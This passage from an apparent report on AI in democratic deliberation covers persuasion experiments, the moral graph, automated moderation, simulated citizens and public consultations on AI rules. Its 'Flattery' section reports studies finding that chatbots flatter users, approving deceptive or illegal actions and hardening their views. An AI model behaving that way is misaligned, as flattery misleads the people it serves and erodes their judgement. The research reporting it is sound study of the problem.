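| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place.

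The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

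These results are a problem for anyone who wants a chatbot to inform people without steering them. The researchers had told the AI to persuade by supplying information, because this had worked best in an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025). A one-sided chatbot may therefore write much like a helpful one. Keeping the answers short would make the chatbot less persuasive, but it would also teach people less. When the AI had to be brief, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100.

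In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues also told a chatbot to argue for one side and found no extra effect on beliefs. Their participants were researching facts and could steer the conversation with their own questions, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were discussing a policy with a chatbot told to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues also used newer models. Given these differences, the earlier null result doesn't show that a slanted chatbot is harmless in a deliberation.

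When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. This makes AI persuasion less of a worry for elections in the distant future. It is less reassuring for deliberative polls, because organisers give the final questionnaire at the end of the event, when a slanted chatbot would have close to its full effect on the published result.

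Organisers can instruct a chatbot to give the best case for each side, whichever side a participant asks about, and can tell participants what its instructions are. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which people saw either a general warning or none before talking to a persuasive chatbot. Some were also told the chatbot's specific motives. As the title indicates, the warnings helped. But an unrestricted AI made about 37 claims in one of Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, and a warning doesn't identify which claims are false.

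### Flattery

A chatbot may reinforce people's existing views even without instructions to persuade. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), users of agreeable models became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, but still preferred those models.

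That research was about personal advice. The closest evidence for politics is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly because it presented facts on one side only. Conversations with a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. Participants in a deliberation may therefore rate their chatbot as fair only because it agreed with them.

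More encouragingly, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that discussing a decision with a chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and most then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who decided without a chatbot. When 249 researchers were asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the gap to widen.

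Conlon and Schwardmann think the likely reason is that even a flattering chatbot mentions considerations the user had missed. On tasks with a right answer, people who used it were slightly more accurate. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the gap between the two sides shrank less but was still no wider than without AI. They also note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, only from some of those instructed to flatter or disagree.

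An ordinary chatbot therefore seems unlikely to turn participants into extremists, but convergence in their views is not always a good sign. On a question of values, two people may move closer because each learned something, or because both moved towards what the model tends to recommend. If all members of a mini-public used the same chatbot, they could look more united than the public would be after weighing the same reasons without it.

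*Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists sycophancy among the risks of using AI in deliberation. It argues that developers should judge such systems by how well they support informed discussion instead of by how much people use them. The system that informs people most safely may also be the least popular, so a company whose income depends on use has a reason to keep judging by use.

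### Asking for reasons: the moral graph

Someone who ticks "oppose" on a questionnaire about nuclear power doesn't tell the pollster why. A human interviewer could ask, but interviewing thousands of people is expensive. A chatbot can base each follow-up question on the last answer, then summarise the person's reasons and let them correct the summary.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use a chatbot interviewer to find out how AI systems should behave in difficult conversations. They want to learn people's values, which, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define as criteria for choosing that people do not treat merely as a means to something else. For example, when you choose a restaurant in which to catch up with a close friend, you want it to be open and to be a place where the two of you can talk intimately. Only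 the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something you care about for its own sake.

The interview begins with a dilemma. For example, a user tells ChatGPT that she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what she should do. The participant writes how she thinks ChatGPT should respond. Her first answer may be a rule, such as sending the girl to a religious leader, or a slogan about a woman's body. The interviewing chatbot then asks about the participant's personal experiences and people she admires, to find out what the rule or slogan is meant to protect. A participant who suggests a religious leader might want the girl to have help from someone with more experience of life. The chatbot writes this up as a "values card", which the participant edits until it matches what she means.

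Next, participants compare values that others have contributed. A language model writes a short story about someone who used to be guided by one value in a certain situation and is now guided by another. In one story, a parent who used to focus on instilling discipline comes to think that igniting a child's curiosity covers everything that mattered about discipline. Participants judge whether the parent has become wiser, rather than which value they like better. Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there.

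If most people agree that the new value is wiser than the old one, and few think the opposite, the software draws an arrow from the old to the new and labels it with the context. The network of arrows is the *moral graph*. Developers could then train a model to follow the values that people consider wisest in each kind of conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues prefer this to averaging or voting, which would discard people's knowledge of when each value applies and what they have learned from experience.

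*OpenAI x DFT*, a report from the Meaning Alignment Institute, describes the first trial, which OpenAI funded. The 500 participants resembled the American population in age, sex and party, and each took about 15 to 20 minutes. Of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider, the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. Democrats and Republicans often agreed that a third value was wiser than the ones they had each started with. Afterwards, 71 percent of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75 percent said they had gained substantial respect for people across the political divide.

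A LessWrong summary, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, adds that 89 percent of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top without anyone appointing those people as experts. A poll cannot do this because it counts every answer equally.

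However, each arrow had few votes. Each participant judged three stories, so there were about 1,500 judgements, or at most 21 per arrow on average. With 21 votes, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, and perhaps ten of those votes would come from each party. This is weak evidence that Democrats and Republicans agreed about any particular arrow, though the pattern across dozens of arrows is more convincing.

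The stories may also have encouraged agreement. A story in which a parent "realises" that curiosity covers everything presents the change as progress, and most readers will agree with a sympathetic character. The researchers could measure how much this matters by giving half the participants the story in reverse. If many of them also approved of a parent who moved from curiosity to discipline, the arrow from discipline to curiosity would reflect how the story was told.

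People who agree on values may still disagree about what to do. The participants who agreed on how a chatbot should talk to a pregnant girl still had different views on abortion. Konya and colleagues' terminal wants have the same limitation, since nearly everyone shares the deepest ones but may disagree about how to act on them. A moral graph is therefore more useful for deciding how an adviser should behave than what the law should be. The researchers expect satisfaction to fall once a model trained on a moral graph does things some people dislike.

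### Automated moderation

*AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) describes a test of a modest version of an AI moderator. Researchers paired people for online conversations on a divisive political subject and gave some of them an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase a message before they sent it. The writer could accept a suggestion, edit the message or send it unchanged. The assistant improved the quality of the conversations and made people more willing to give their opponents a fair hearing.

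Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform, which Fishkin's colleagues use for deliberative polls, automates more of the moderator's job. Participants meet by video in small groups and queue to speak. The software limits each speaker's time, prompts people who have been silent and takes the group through the agenda. Participants can report abuse or vote to move on. Most of this depends more on tracking time and who has spoken than on understanding the arguments. A human moderator can also notice that someone looks upset, or ask a speaker to explain a vague remark.

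Its developers report that participants rate these discussions about as highly as discussions with human moderators. Fishkin and Bolotnyy's larger follow-up to America in One Room also used automated moderators. Comparing participants with a control group that does not deliberate, as in that experiment, can show that an automated event changes opinions, but not that a program moderates as well as a person. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign groups to a human or automated moderator, give them the same briefing and experts, and compare who spoke, what participants learned and how their views changed. Even a slightly worse program might be worth using, since the realistic alternative for most people is no moderated discussion.

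### Waves in Camden

The British think tank Demos is running a €1 million trial called Waves with two English councils. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes the first part, in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents answered an open question about what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care. Demos then selected 41 of them by lot, to reflect Camden's population, for three online sessions on adult social care. The group's ideas went back to the wider public for comment, and the group was to meet again to consider the comments and reach its conclusions.

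The design is meant to combine the reach of a survey with the depth of an assembly. Unlike a single event, it gives residents who weren't selected a chance to react before the conclusions are final. But the 41 were drawn by lottery only from people who had answered the first question, so anyone who had ignored it could not be selected.

Demos held part of the discussions with audio only, to see whether this would help people speak up or make it harder for them to build relationships. It did not seem to help people speak up much, and several participants said they would have preferred to see each other. Starting each session with video was important because people could then remember who they were talking to after the cameras went off. The organisers concluded that video is key to building relationships.

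Demos also went without trained facilitators for part of the time, because their cost limits how many small groups can meet at once. Participants ran these discussions themselves, and software nudged people who had not spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Frequently reshuffling the groups also helped, since people brought ideas from their previous tables. But several participants found even 10 to 15 minutes too long without a facilitator, and one reported that two people hardly spoke, seemingly because they were nervous.

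Between 83 and 93 percent of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their views in the self-run discussions. If all 41 responded, between three and seven people did not agree. Someone who agreed may still have been too nervous to speak, so a record of how long each person spoke would be a better test, and the software could easily produce one. Demos considers the case for doing without human facilitators unproven, which seems right after one trial of 41 people who experienced discussions both with and without them.

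### The AI penalty

All of this assumes that people are willing to join a deliberation in which AI plays a part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this assumption in February 2025 with 1,850 people, chosen to be representative of German adults. They described 12 tasks in running a deliberation, such as recruiting a balanced group, summarising contributions, checking facts and keeping the tone civil. Each respondent read descriptions of six randomly chosen tasks. Three of these, also chosen at random, said that AI would do the task, and the other three said that a human would. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

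Interest was 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) lower when AI did the task, and expected quality was 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations) lower. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this modest drop the *AI penalty*. It was largest among people who saw large risks or few benefits in AI, and there was little or no penalty among people with favourable views of AI. People were also somewhat less keen to take part in an AI-run discussion if they had little experience of AI or doubted that a machine could develop a personality or a sense of humour.

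A mini-public can become less representative if using AI makes some people even slightly less willing to take part. Suppose that half the population distrusts AI, and that 5 percent of everyone invited would join an assembly run by humans. If only 4 percent of the distrustful half would join one that uses AI, while the other half's rate stays the same, the distrustful will make up 44 percent of the volunteers instead of half. This might not matter much in an assembly on hospitals, but in one on AI regulation the missing people would be those most likely to want strict rules. Organisers can correct for this with a quota based on attitudes to AI, much as Climate Assembly UK used a quota for concern about the climate.

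The experiment measured reactions to a description, and people often change their minds about a technology once they have used it. Participants in tests of the Habermas Machine preferred its statements to those of human mediators. But they had already agreed to take part, whereas most people who open an invitation to an assembly will have only a description to judge by. Results may also differ in other countries, and attitudes to AI could have changed since early 2025.

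### What organisers use AI for

Respondents in the German survey minded AI fact-checking no more than human fact-checking, but they were especially wary of AI that summarises contributions, sorts arguments or combines opinions. Governments nevertheless often use AI for this kind of work. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), a German foundation, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reviewed 50 cases of AI in public participation from 22 countries. Of the nine types of use they identified, the most widespread were analysing large numbers of contributions, answering citizens' questions through virtual assistants, and translating. In Cambridge, England, for example, an AI tool halved the time needed to analyse written replies to a consultation in 2024.

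These are mainly jobs that officials already had to do and could not keep up with. Facilitating and moderating discussions are also on the list but are less common. Because the review is a collection of examples, it can't show how many consultations use AI or how well most of them work. It warns about biased data, a lack of transparency, dependence on companies' closed systems, and the exclusion of people who are less comfortable with technology.

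### Keeping people in practice

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, that an assembly is valuable for the skills its members practise as well as for its recommendations. They name seven of these "muscles": self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (sharing feelings and tolerating conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation. The skills weaken without use, which is a concern when an AI tool does the work in a person's place. The same tool can also strengthen a skill, depending on the setting.

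Chwalisz and colleagues count translation and live captions as strengthening dialogue, because they help people respond to each other directly. A program that drafts a participant's contribution for her replaces that dialogue. A chatbot gives people practice in self-reflection if it asks them to articulate their own values, but not if it infers their position from their age and postcode. Some practitioners told the researchers that when a model summarises a group's discussion and presents the summary as "what you said", it puts a layer of plastic wrap between people and their own words. These practitioners prefer a rough first summary that a facilitator checks and the group then revises.

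Some critics object to AI moderators that decide who speaks and enforce strict time limits regardless of emotion or speaking style. Stanford's speaking queue is similar in some respects. These critics would rather have software send private suggestions to inexperienced facilitators to help them improve. Their objection is strongest where a trained human is available. In Camden, the groups without a facilitator were awkward at first but learned to run their own conversations, which suggests that a fairly simple prompt can leave people room to practise.

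The claim that assemblies build lasting skills is plausible, but Chwalisz and colleagues present it partly as a hypothesis and leave measuring the effects of different designs to future work. A useful test would have some groups deliberate with an AI tool and others without it, then bring both back a few months later to discuss a new subject without AI. If the groups that had used the tool listened less, or relied more on whoever seemed confident, the tool would have saved time but left them less able to deliberate. A council that wants one recommendation by next month might accept that trade-off, but one that plans to consult the same residents every year would have more to lose.

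## Predicting considered judgements with simulated participants

A council can put only a few questions a year to a citizens' assembly, even if software does much of the work of running it. If researchers could predict what an assembly would conclude, the council could use predictions for its other questions. Political scientists have estimated informed opinion from survey data since the 1990s. Newer proposals use a *simulated participant*, a language model prompted or trained to answer as a given person or type of person would.

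### Estimating informed opinion from surveys

Larry Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter?*, describes a study he published in 1996 on the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He compared people's actual votes with those they would have cast if they had been "fully informed". Nobody can observe the second kind of vote, so he estimated it from the choices of well-informed people with similar backgrounds. In its simplest form, the method fits this equation to a survey:

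*S* = *a* + *bK* + *cD* + *dKD*

*S* is the probability that a person supports a policy or candidate. *K* is the person's political knowledge, from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz or the interviewer's rating. *D* is a background characteristic, such as having a degree (1 if the person has one, 0 if not). The last term, an interaction, lets knowledge affect support more in one group than in the other. Real models include many characteristics, each with its own interaction, and use a curve that keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. The researcher then sets *K* to 1 for everyone, leaves their backgrounds unchanged, and averages the predictions.

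Suppose a survey asks about a licence for large AI models, and the best fit is *S* = 0.30 + 0.30*K* + 0.20*D* − 0.10*KD*.

| Group | Share of public | Average knowledge | Support now | Predicted support at *K* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 60% | 0.4 | 42% | 60% |
| Degree | 40% | 0.7 | 64% | 70% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.52 | 51% | 64% |

The estimate of informed support is 64 percent, 13 points above the poll result. A pollster who counted only the best-informed respondents would get a higher figure, because graduates are over-represented among them.

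Bartels found that the average voter's probability of choosing a candidate was about ten points away from the estimate for a fully informed voter. These differences partly cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Scott Althaus applied the method to policy questions and estimated that an informed American public would be more liberal on matters such as abortion and more conservative about the size of government.

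The main objection is that nobody assigned the knowledge at random. Suppose that people who distrust technology companies read more about AI and also want it licensed, whether or not they have a degree. The estimated effect of knowledge would then include support that comes from distrust, and the 13-point rise could appear even if learning about AI changed nobody's mind. The estimate for people without a degree is especially unreliable because few of them score near 1.

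Martin Gilens avoided this problem in a 2001 study by telling randomly chosen survey respondents a relevant fact, such as that the crime rate had fallen. These facts changed people's policy preferences, and the effect was largest among those who already knew the most about politics in general. So even respondents with the top score on a general quiz were not fully informed about the specific policy.

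The method also leaves out discussion. At the deliberative poll in Dallas, Democrats turned sharply against giving every newborn a government bond. A regression on the first questionnaire could have predicted this only if well-informed Democrats already opposed the bonds.

### Leike's simulated deliberative democracy

A model trained on records of real deliberations might learn how discussion changes people's views. Jan Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, suggested building one to decide how AI systems should handle questions about values, such as what a chatbot should tell someone who asks about abortion. Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote that technology companies mostly made these decisions unilaterally. A mini-public could write general rules for a chatbot, but it could not judge every example used to train the chatbot on those rules. He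 estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and developers may need answers to millions of questions.

Developers would first collect difficult questions from chatbot conversations. They would then hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them in groups, with an AI assistant to look up facts and explain the arguments. The developers would record everything. Each participant would also write a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views. Leike prefers this to a list of demographic traits because people with the same traits often disagree.

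A language model would learn to imitate each participant, given their description of themselves. To answer a new question, the developers would run many copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them deliberate, and combine their conclusions. Leike imagines a button next to each ChatGPT answer that lets a user object to the answer. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public, whose discussion the user could read or join. If the mini-public disagreed with ChatGPT's answer, the case could go to a human reviewer.

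Leike calculated that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, produced text for about 1/200 of the cost of paying the fastest typist the American minimum wage. At $7.25 an hour, that is less than 4 cents for as much text as the typist would produce in an hour, so a dollar would buy more than 25 hours of simulated talk.

The developers would still have to choose a rule for combining the conclusions. Leike considers a debate in which the copies reach a compromise, an ordinary ranked vote, and quadratic voting. In quadratic voting, each participant has a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on an issue uses *n*² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit and three use 9. This lets a minority put more votes into the issues it cares about most. Developers can prevent simulated participants from secretly trading votes, as real voters might. They can also rerun the deliberation with another rule or different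 participants to see whether the answer changes.

Leike presents the plan as a cheap approximation to human decisions, not a replacement for them, and as a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition. The simulated people would keep the values people hold now, so the developers would have to record new deliberations as people's values changed. He acknowledges that models may fall back on stereotypes and that the people in the recordings would have far more influence than anyone else. He also considers it technically difficult to simulate someone changing their mind during a discussion. This is a serious gap, because a model that copies how participants talk but leaves their opinions unchanged would only reproduce the results of an opinion poll, at greater expense.

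### Digital representatives

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, tested a small part of this idea. They used the opinions and critiques that 2,290 people had written in the Habermas Machine experiments. They trained models to write the critique a particular person would have written, given the question, the draft group statement and that person's original opinion. The training data came from 1,828 of the participants, and they tested the models on the other 462.

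One participant accepted a draft about a wealth tax but worried that a severe tax would drive rich people abroad. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the records generated a similar reply, agreeing with the draft and warning that people might leave. Without this training, the same model generated a reply doubting the need for the tax and suggesting helping poorer people find jobs. A trained model with only 1 billion parameters generated only praise for how the draft captured the nuances.

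Jarrett and colleagues argue that a good representative has the same effect on the outcome as the person it represents, even if it uses different words. If *g*(*ω*) is how much a person would like outcome *ω*, they compare the average of *g* when the person takes part with the average when the model takes part instead. The smaller the difference, the better the representative. Their full definition uses the largest difference over a class of decision procedures, but they tested only one procedure.

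When trained models wrote the critiques, the revised statements scored about as well as those based on the real critiques, whether the models replaced one member of the group or all of them. Critiques from untrained models led to significantly worse scores.

These results are encouraging, but no human judged them. A model wrote the critique, another revised the statement, and a third estimated how much the person would have liked it. The participants had also written their own opinions, so the representatives didn't have to work out anyone's basic position. Jarrett and colleagues accept that people would need to confirm the results.

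Judging a representative by the outcome can also hide mistakes about people the procedure ignores. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that replacing a single critique made little difference even when the substitute was poor, probably because the system that revised the statements ignored unusual critiques. Suppose Carl is the only member of his group who objects to a draft, and his representative says he is happy with it. If the system would have ignored his objection, the statement stays the same and the representative gets a perfect score. A better test would include asking Carl whether the critique expressed his view.

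### A simulated assembly as a training target

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used simulated citizens to change a language model's preferences. They had found political bias in several models, along with a tendency to value some people's lives more than others'. They proposed retraining models to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly.

For each question, the researchers drew six profiles from American census data, including age, occupation, income and state, and made each one a Democrat or a Republican at random. A language model with 70 billion parameters then played each citizen and chose between two outcomes, ranging from a national carbon tax to the gift of a kayak. If four of the six chose the first outcome, its target probability was 4/6. The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce these probabilities on about 10,000 questions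 and tested it on another 2,550. Its agreement with the majority of the simulated citizens rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

This shows that developers can train a model to match a chosen set of preferences, including on questions it has not seen, but not that those preferences resemble anyone's considered judgements. The 90.6 percent measures agreement with simulated rather than actual American citizens. The simulated citizens received no briefing and did not talk to each other, so the procedure was closer to a poll than to an assembly.

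Six citizens is also a small sample. If 60 percent of the simulated population preferred one outcome, six randomly drawn citizens would give it a majority only 54 percent of the time, tie 28 percent of the time, and favour the other outcome 18 percent of the time. These sampling errors partly average out in training on thousands of questions, but a larger sample would not correct a mistake in how the model portrays a type of person.

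The instructions add another bias. Mazeika and colleagues told the model not to assume far-left views when it played a Democrat and not to assume moderate views when it played a Republican. They may have been correcting for the model's tendencies, but the wording pushes Democrats towards the centre and Republicans away from it. Anyone who used the results as a public mandate would have to justify both instructions.

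### Simulated answers compared with real ones

Jarrett and colleagues note that models prompted with demographic traits can capture a group's general sentiment but are less reliable at a finer level. Interviews make them more reliable. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The model's answers matched the participants' about 69 percent of the time. When participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 percent of the time, so the model was about 85 percent as accurate as they were.

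A broader test in 2025, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* by Tianyi Peng and colleagues, was less favourable. It compared people with simulations based on detailed personal data in 19 studies. The simulated answers were about 75 percent accurate, but simulations that used only demographic information did just as well. The correlation between real and simulated answers was only about 0.2, and the simulations did worse on politics than on social and personality questions. Accuracy can be high when correlation is low because a model that always gives the most common answer will often be right, as with Remesh's predicted votes.

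Simulated answers also tend to vary too little within groups. Suppose that 70 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support a policy, and that the parties are the same size. A model that gives everyone the most common answer in their party will put all the Democrats in favour and all the Republicans against. It will estimate overall support at 50 percent, close to the true 55 percent, and predict 65 percent of individuals correctly. But it will show a gap of 100 points between the parties instead of 30, and it will leave out the Democrats who oppose the policy and the Republicans who support it.

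This error would do more damage in a deliberation than in a poll. In a real group, a Republican who supports the policy can give the others reasons that fit their values. A simulation that leaves her out misses one way the group might have changed its mind.

James Bisbee and colleagues reported similar problems in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). ChatGPT's average answers were close to those in a national survey, but its answers varied less than people's did. Its answers also changed with small differences in the prompt, and the same prompt gave different results three months later. The order of the options can matter too. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. They treat this as a sign of indifference and average the answers from both orders. A researcher who used only one order would have recorded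 a preference that depended on it.

The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may be more accurate. But most of the tests compare simulated answers with what people say in ordinary surveys. A model could pass them all and still be unable to predict what the same people would think after a weekend of hearing evidence and discussing it.

### Rehearsing a deliberation

Simulations can help organisers prepare even if they aren't very accurate. Before inviting anyone, organisers could run simulated groups on two versions of a briefing and look for questions that neither version answers. They could also check whether the agenda leaves enough time for a difficult choice. Jarrett and colleagues have this kind of use in mind, but write that real people must still evaluate whatever organisers design using simulations.

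*Artificial Utopia* (2025) matches simulation methods to problems that citizens' assemblies face, such as failing to reach a consensus or reaching one that leaves people worse off. Game theory can measure what individuals give up to reach agreement. Models of many interacting agents, each following simple rules, can show whether a group tends to polarise or form coalitions. Language models can represent attitudes that people express in words. Using several methods helps because they are unlikely to share all the same errors.

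Organisers can find some problems by rehearsing a deliberation with simulated participants. If the simulated participants misunderstand a question, for example, the organisers can easily rewrite it. But a smooth rehearsal doesn't prove that there are no problems. Real participants may still walk out of a discussion about a sensitive subject, even if simulated ones discussed it politely for three hours.

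### Practising on predicted opinions

Simulations can also help people learn to deliberate. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for practising consensus-building. An AI first interviewed 90 Americans about their lives, the minimum wage and whether companies should prefer domestic applicants to foreign ones. A user writes a policy, and a language model predicts from the transcripts how much each interviewee would support it. The user can listen to 60 to 90 seconds of an interviewee's recorded reasons and experiences, then revise the policy and see how the predictions change.

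Ravi and colleagues tested Agora on 44 American university students. About half used the full tool, and the rest saw only how support was distributed, without the recordings or reasons. Students with the full tool rated their understanding of others at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.72 in the other group. Their policies were also more likely to acknowledge opposing views, averaging 0.59 out of 1, compared with 0.31. The policies did not become significantly more specific or better justified. The sample was small, the students rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they behaved differently in a later discussion with real people.

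Both groups raised predicted support from about 50 percent to between 70 and 75 percent. Some students who could not hear the reasons raised it by making their policies vaguer, and one described adding words to hide a statement's meaning. An official who saw only the support scores would have thought the two groups equally successful. People who try to maximise a predicted score can learn what raises the score instead of what would satisfy the people the model represents.

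The predictions matched the interviewees' own positions 82 percent of the time. But Ravi and colleagues checked this only for the two policies the interviewees had voted on before their interviews, and the interviews covered the same issues. The figure does not measure how accurately the model predicts support for a policy a student has just invented, or how an interviewee would feel after hearing the other 89 interviewees. Rough predictions may be good enough for teaching, because the recordings are real and the score isn't used to decide any law.

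### Replacing the participants

Revel and Pénigaud want AI to guide public decisions without determining them. They recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country.

Supporters of replacement can reply that mini-publics already involve a prediction. Revel and Pénigaud observe that the "considered judgement of the public" is hypothetical, because most of the public has not deliberated. The 526 people in Dallas stood in for the whole American electorate. If a model could predict the electorate's considered judgement more accurately than 526 people can, a government that cares only about accuracy would have no reason to convene a mini-public.

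In Dallas, real people held the views that the organisers reported. They could explain what had persuaded them, complain that the briefing was unfair, or refuse to change their minds. A simulated participant can complain too, but only if the model predicts a complaint, and it will probably miss objections that its developers didn't anticipate. A mini-public already requires an inference from the people in the room to everyone else, and a simulation adds a second inference, from the model to the people in the room.

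*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models cannot, even in principle, perform some of the functions of democracy. Some democratic values do not depend on the quality of the result. For example, people may value having a say, and an accurate prediction of what they would have said does not give them one.

People have not consented to the judgements a model predicts they would make. Most citizens have not consented to a mini-public's conclusions either, but they had a chance of being drawn, and its members speak for themselves. A person could give a model permission to vote for her, as she might authorise a lawyer to negotiate, but she would need to see how it would vote and be able to overrule it. Checking its votes properly would take much of the time needed to deliberate, so many people would probably approve them unread. A simulated farmer from Iowa built from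 a census profile does not have even this permission, because no farmer in Iowa has given it.

Leike points out that when a simulated mini-public makes a bad decision, people can read the discussion to see what went wrong, but they have nobody to blame and can only correct the system. In practice, the blame should fall on the official who chose to rely on the simulation, and a government could make this explicit by requiring a named person to sign each decision.

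The case for replacing people with a simulation is stronger when they would not otherwise be consulted. A developer with a million training examples can't convene a mini-public on each one, and the alternative to a simulation may be an employee's guess or a rater's quick opinion. Leike's button also lets users challenge the result. A simulation seems acceptable here if the developer publishes how it works and real people set the general rules. This argument does not extend to a new tax or a nuclear reactor, because a government can ask people about those.

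### How to check a prediction

Leike considers three ways of measuring whether the simulation works. The usual training score measures how well a model predicts people's exact words, which matter little here. Participants could rate how well the model represents them, but they may approve of an articulate version of themselves that reaches conclusions they would not. He thinks the best measure, though also the most expensive, is whether simulated mini-publics reach the same decisions as real ones.

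Suppose researchers run 20 real mini-publics on one question each, at $200,000 apiece, and the simulation predicts 18 of the 20 decisions. The test costs $4 million, and the true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. Researchers would learn more if they asked each mini-public several questions, or if they compared the predicted and actual shares of participants who support each option instead of counting right and wrong decisions.

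Researchers should also compare the model's predictions with participants' answers to the first questionnaire. If 80 percent of participants end a deliberation on the side where they began, a program that repeats their first answers will be right 80 percent of the time without predicting any effect of deliberation. The model is useful only if it does better than that, especially on proposals where opinion changes a lot. In Dallas, predicting no change in Republican support for admitting fewer refugees would have been wrong by 31 points.

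Published deliberations are poor tests of a language model's predictions, because the results may have been in its training data. Researchers would need to record the predictions before a new deliberation begins, on a subject that did not appear in the recordings used to train the model. They should report errors separately for different groups. They would also have to keep testing, because people's values and the models both change. If governments replaced most real mini-publics with simulated ones, researchers would have fewer real results to test the predictions against.

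## Public deliberation about how AI should behave

Researchers can test a simulated mini-public only by comparing it with real ones. Companies and governments have consulted the public several times since 2022 on how AI systems should behave, and they often call the result democratic or deliberative. The table classifies each main exercise as a survey, opinion mapping (in which participants vote on each other's statements) or a deliberation.

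| Exercise | Kind | Who took part | Context they received | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Opinion mapping | 1,002 American adults | Example rules and each other's statements | An experimental model and one new principle for Claude |
| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | Deliberation | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Briefing, experts and discussion | Advice to Meta |
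| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | Survey with some opinion mapping | About 1,000 people per round, from dozens of countries | Each other's answers | Public data |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four possible answers to each prompt | Some changes to OpenAI's rules |
| Stanford's forum on AI agents, 2025 | Deliberation | People in the US and India | Briefing, experts and discussion | Advice to several companies |
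| Snohomish County's assembly, 2026 | Deliberation | 29 or 40 residents (reports differ) | Three weekends of experts and discussion | 35 recommendations to the county council |

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude language models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Its staff write a list of principles, known as the constitution. During training, a language model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Thousands of these choices serve the same purpose as human ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Whoever writes these principles therefore influences how the model behaves, and anyone can read them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers a constitution easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of hired raters.

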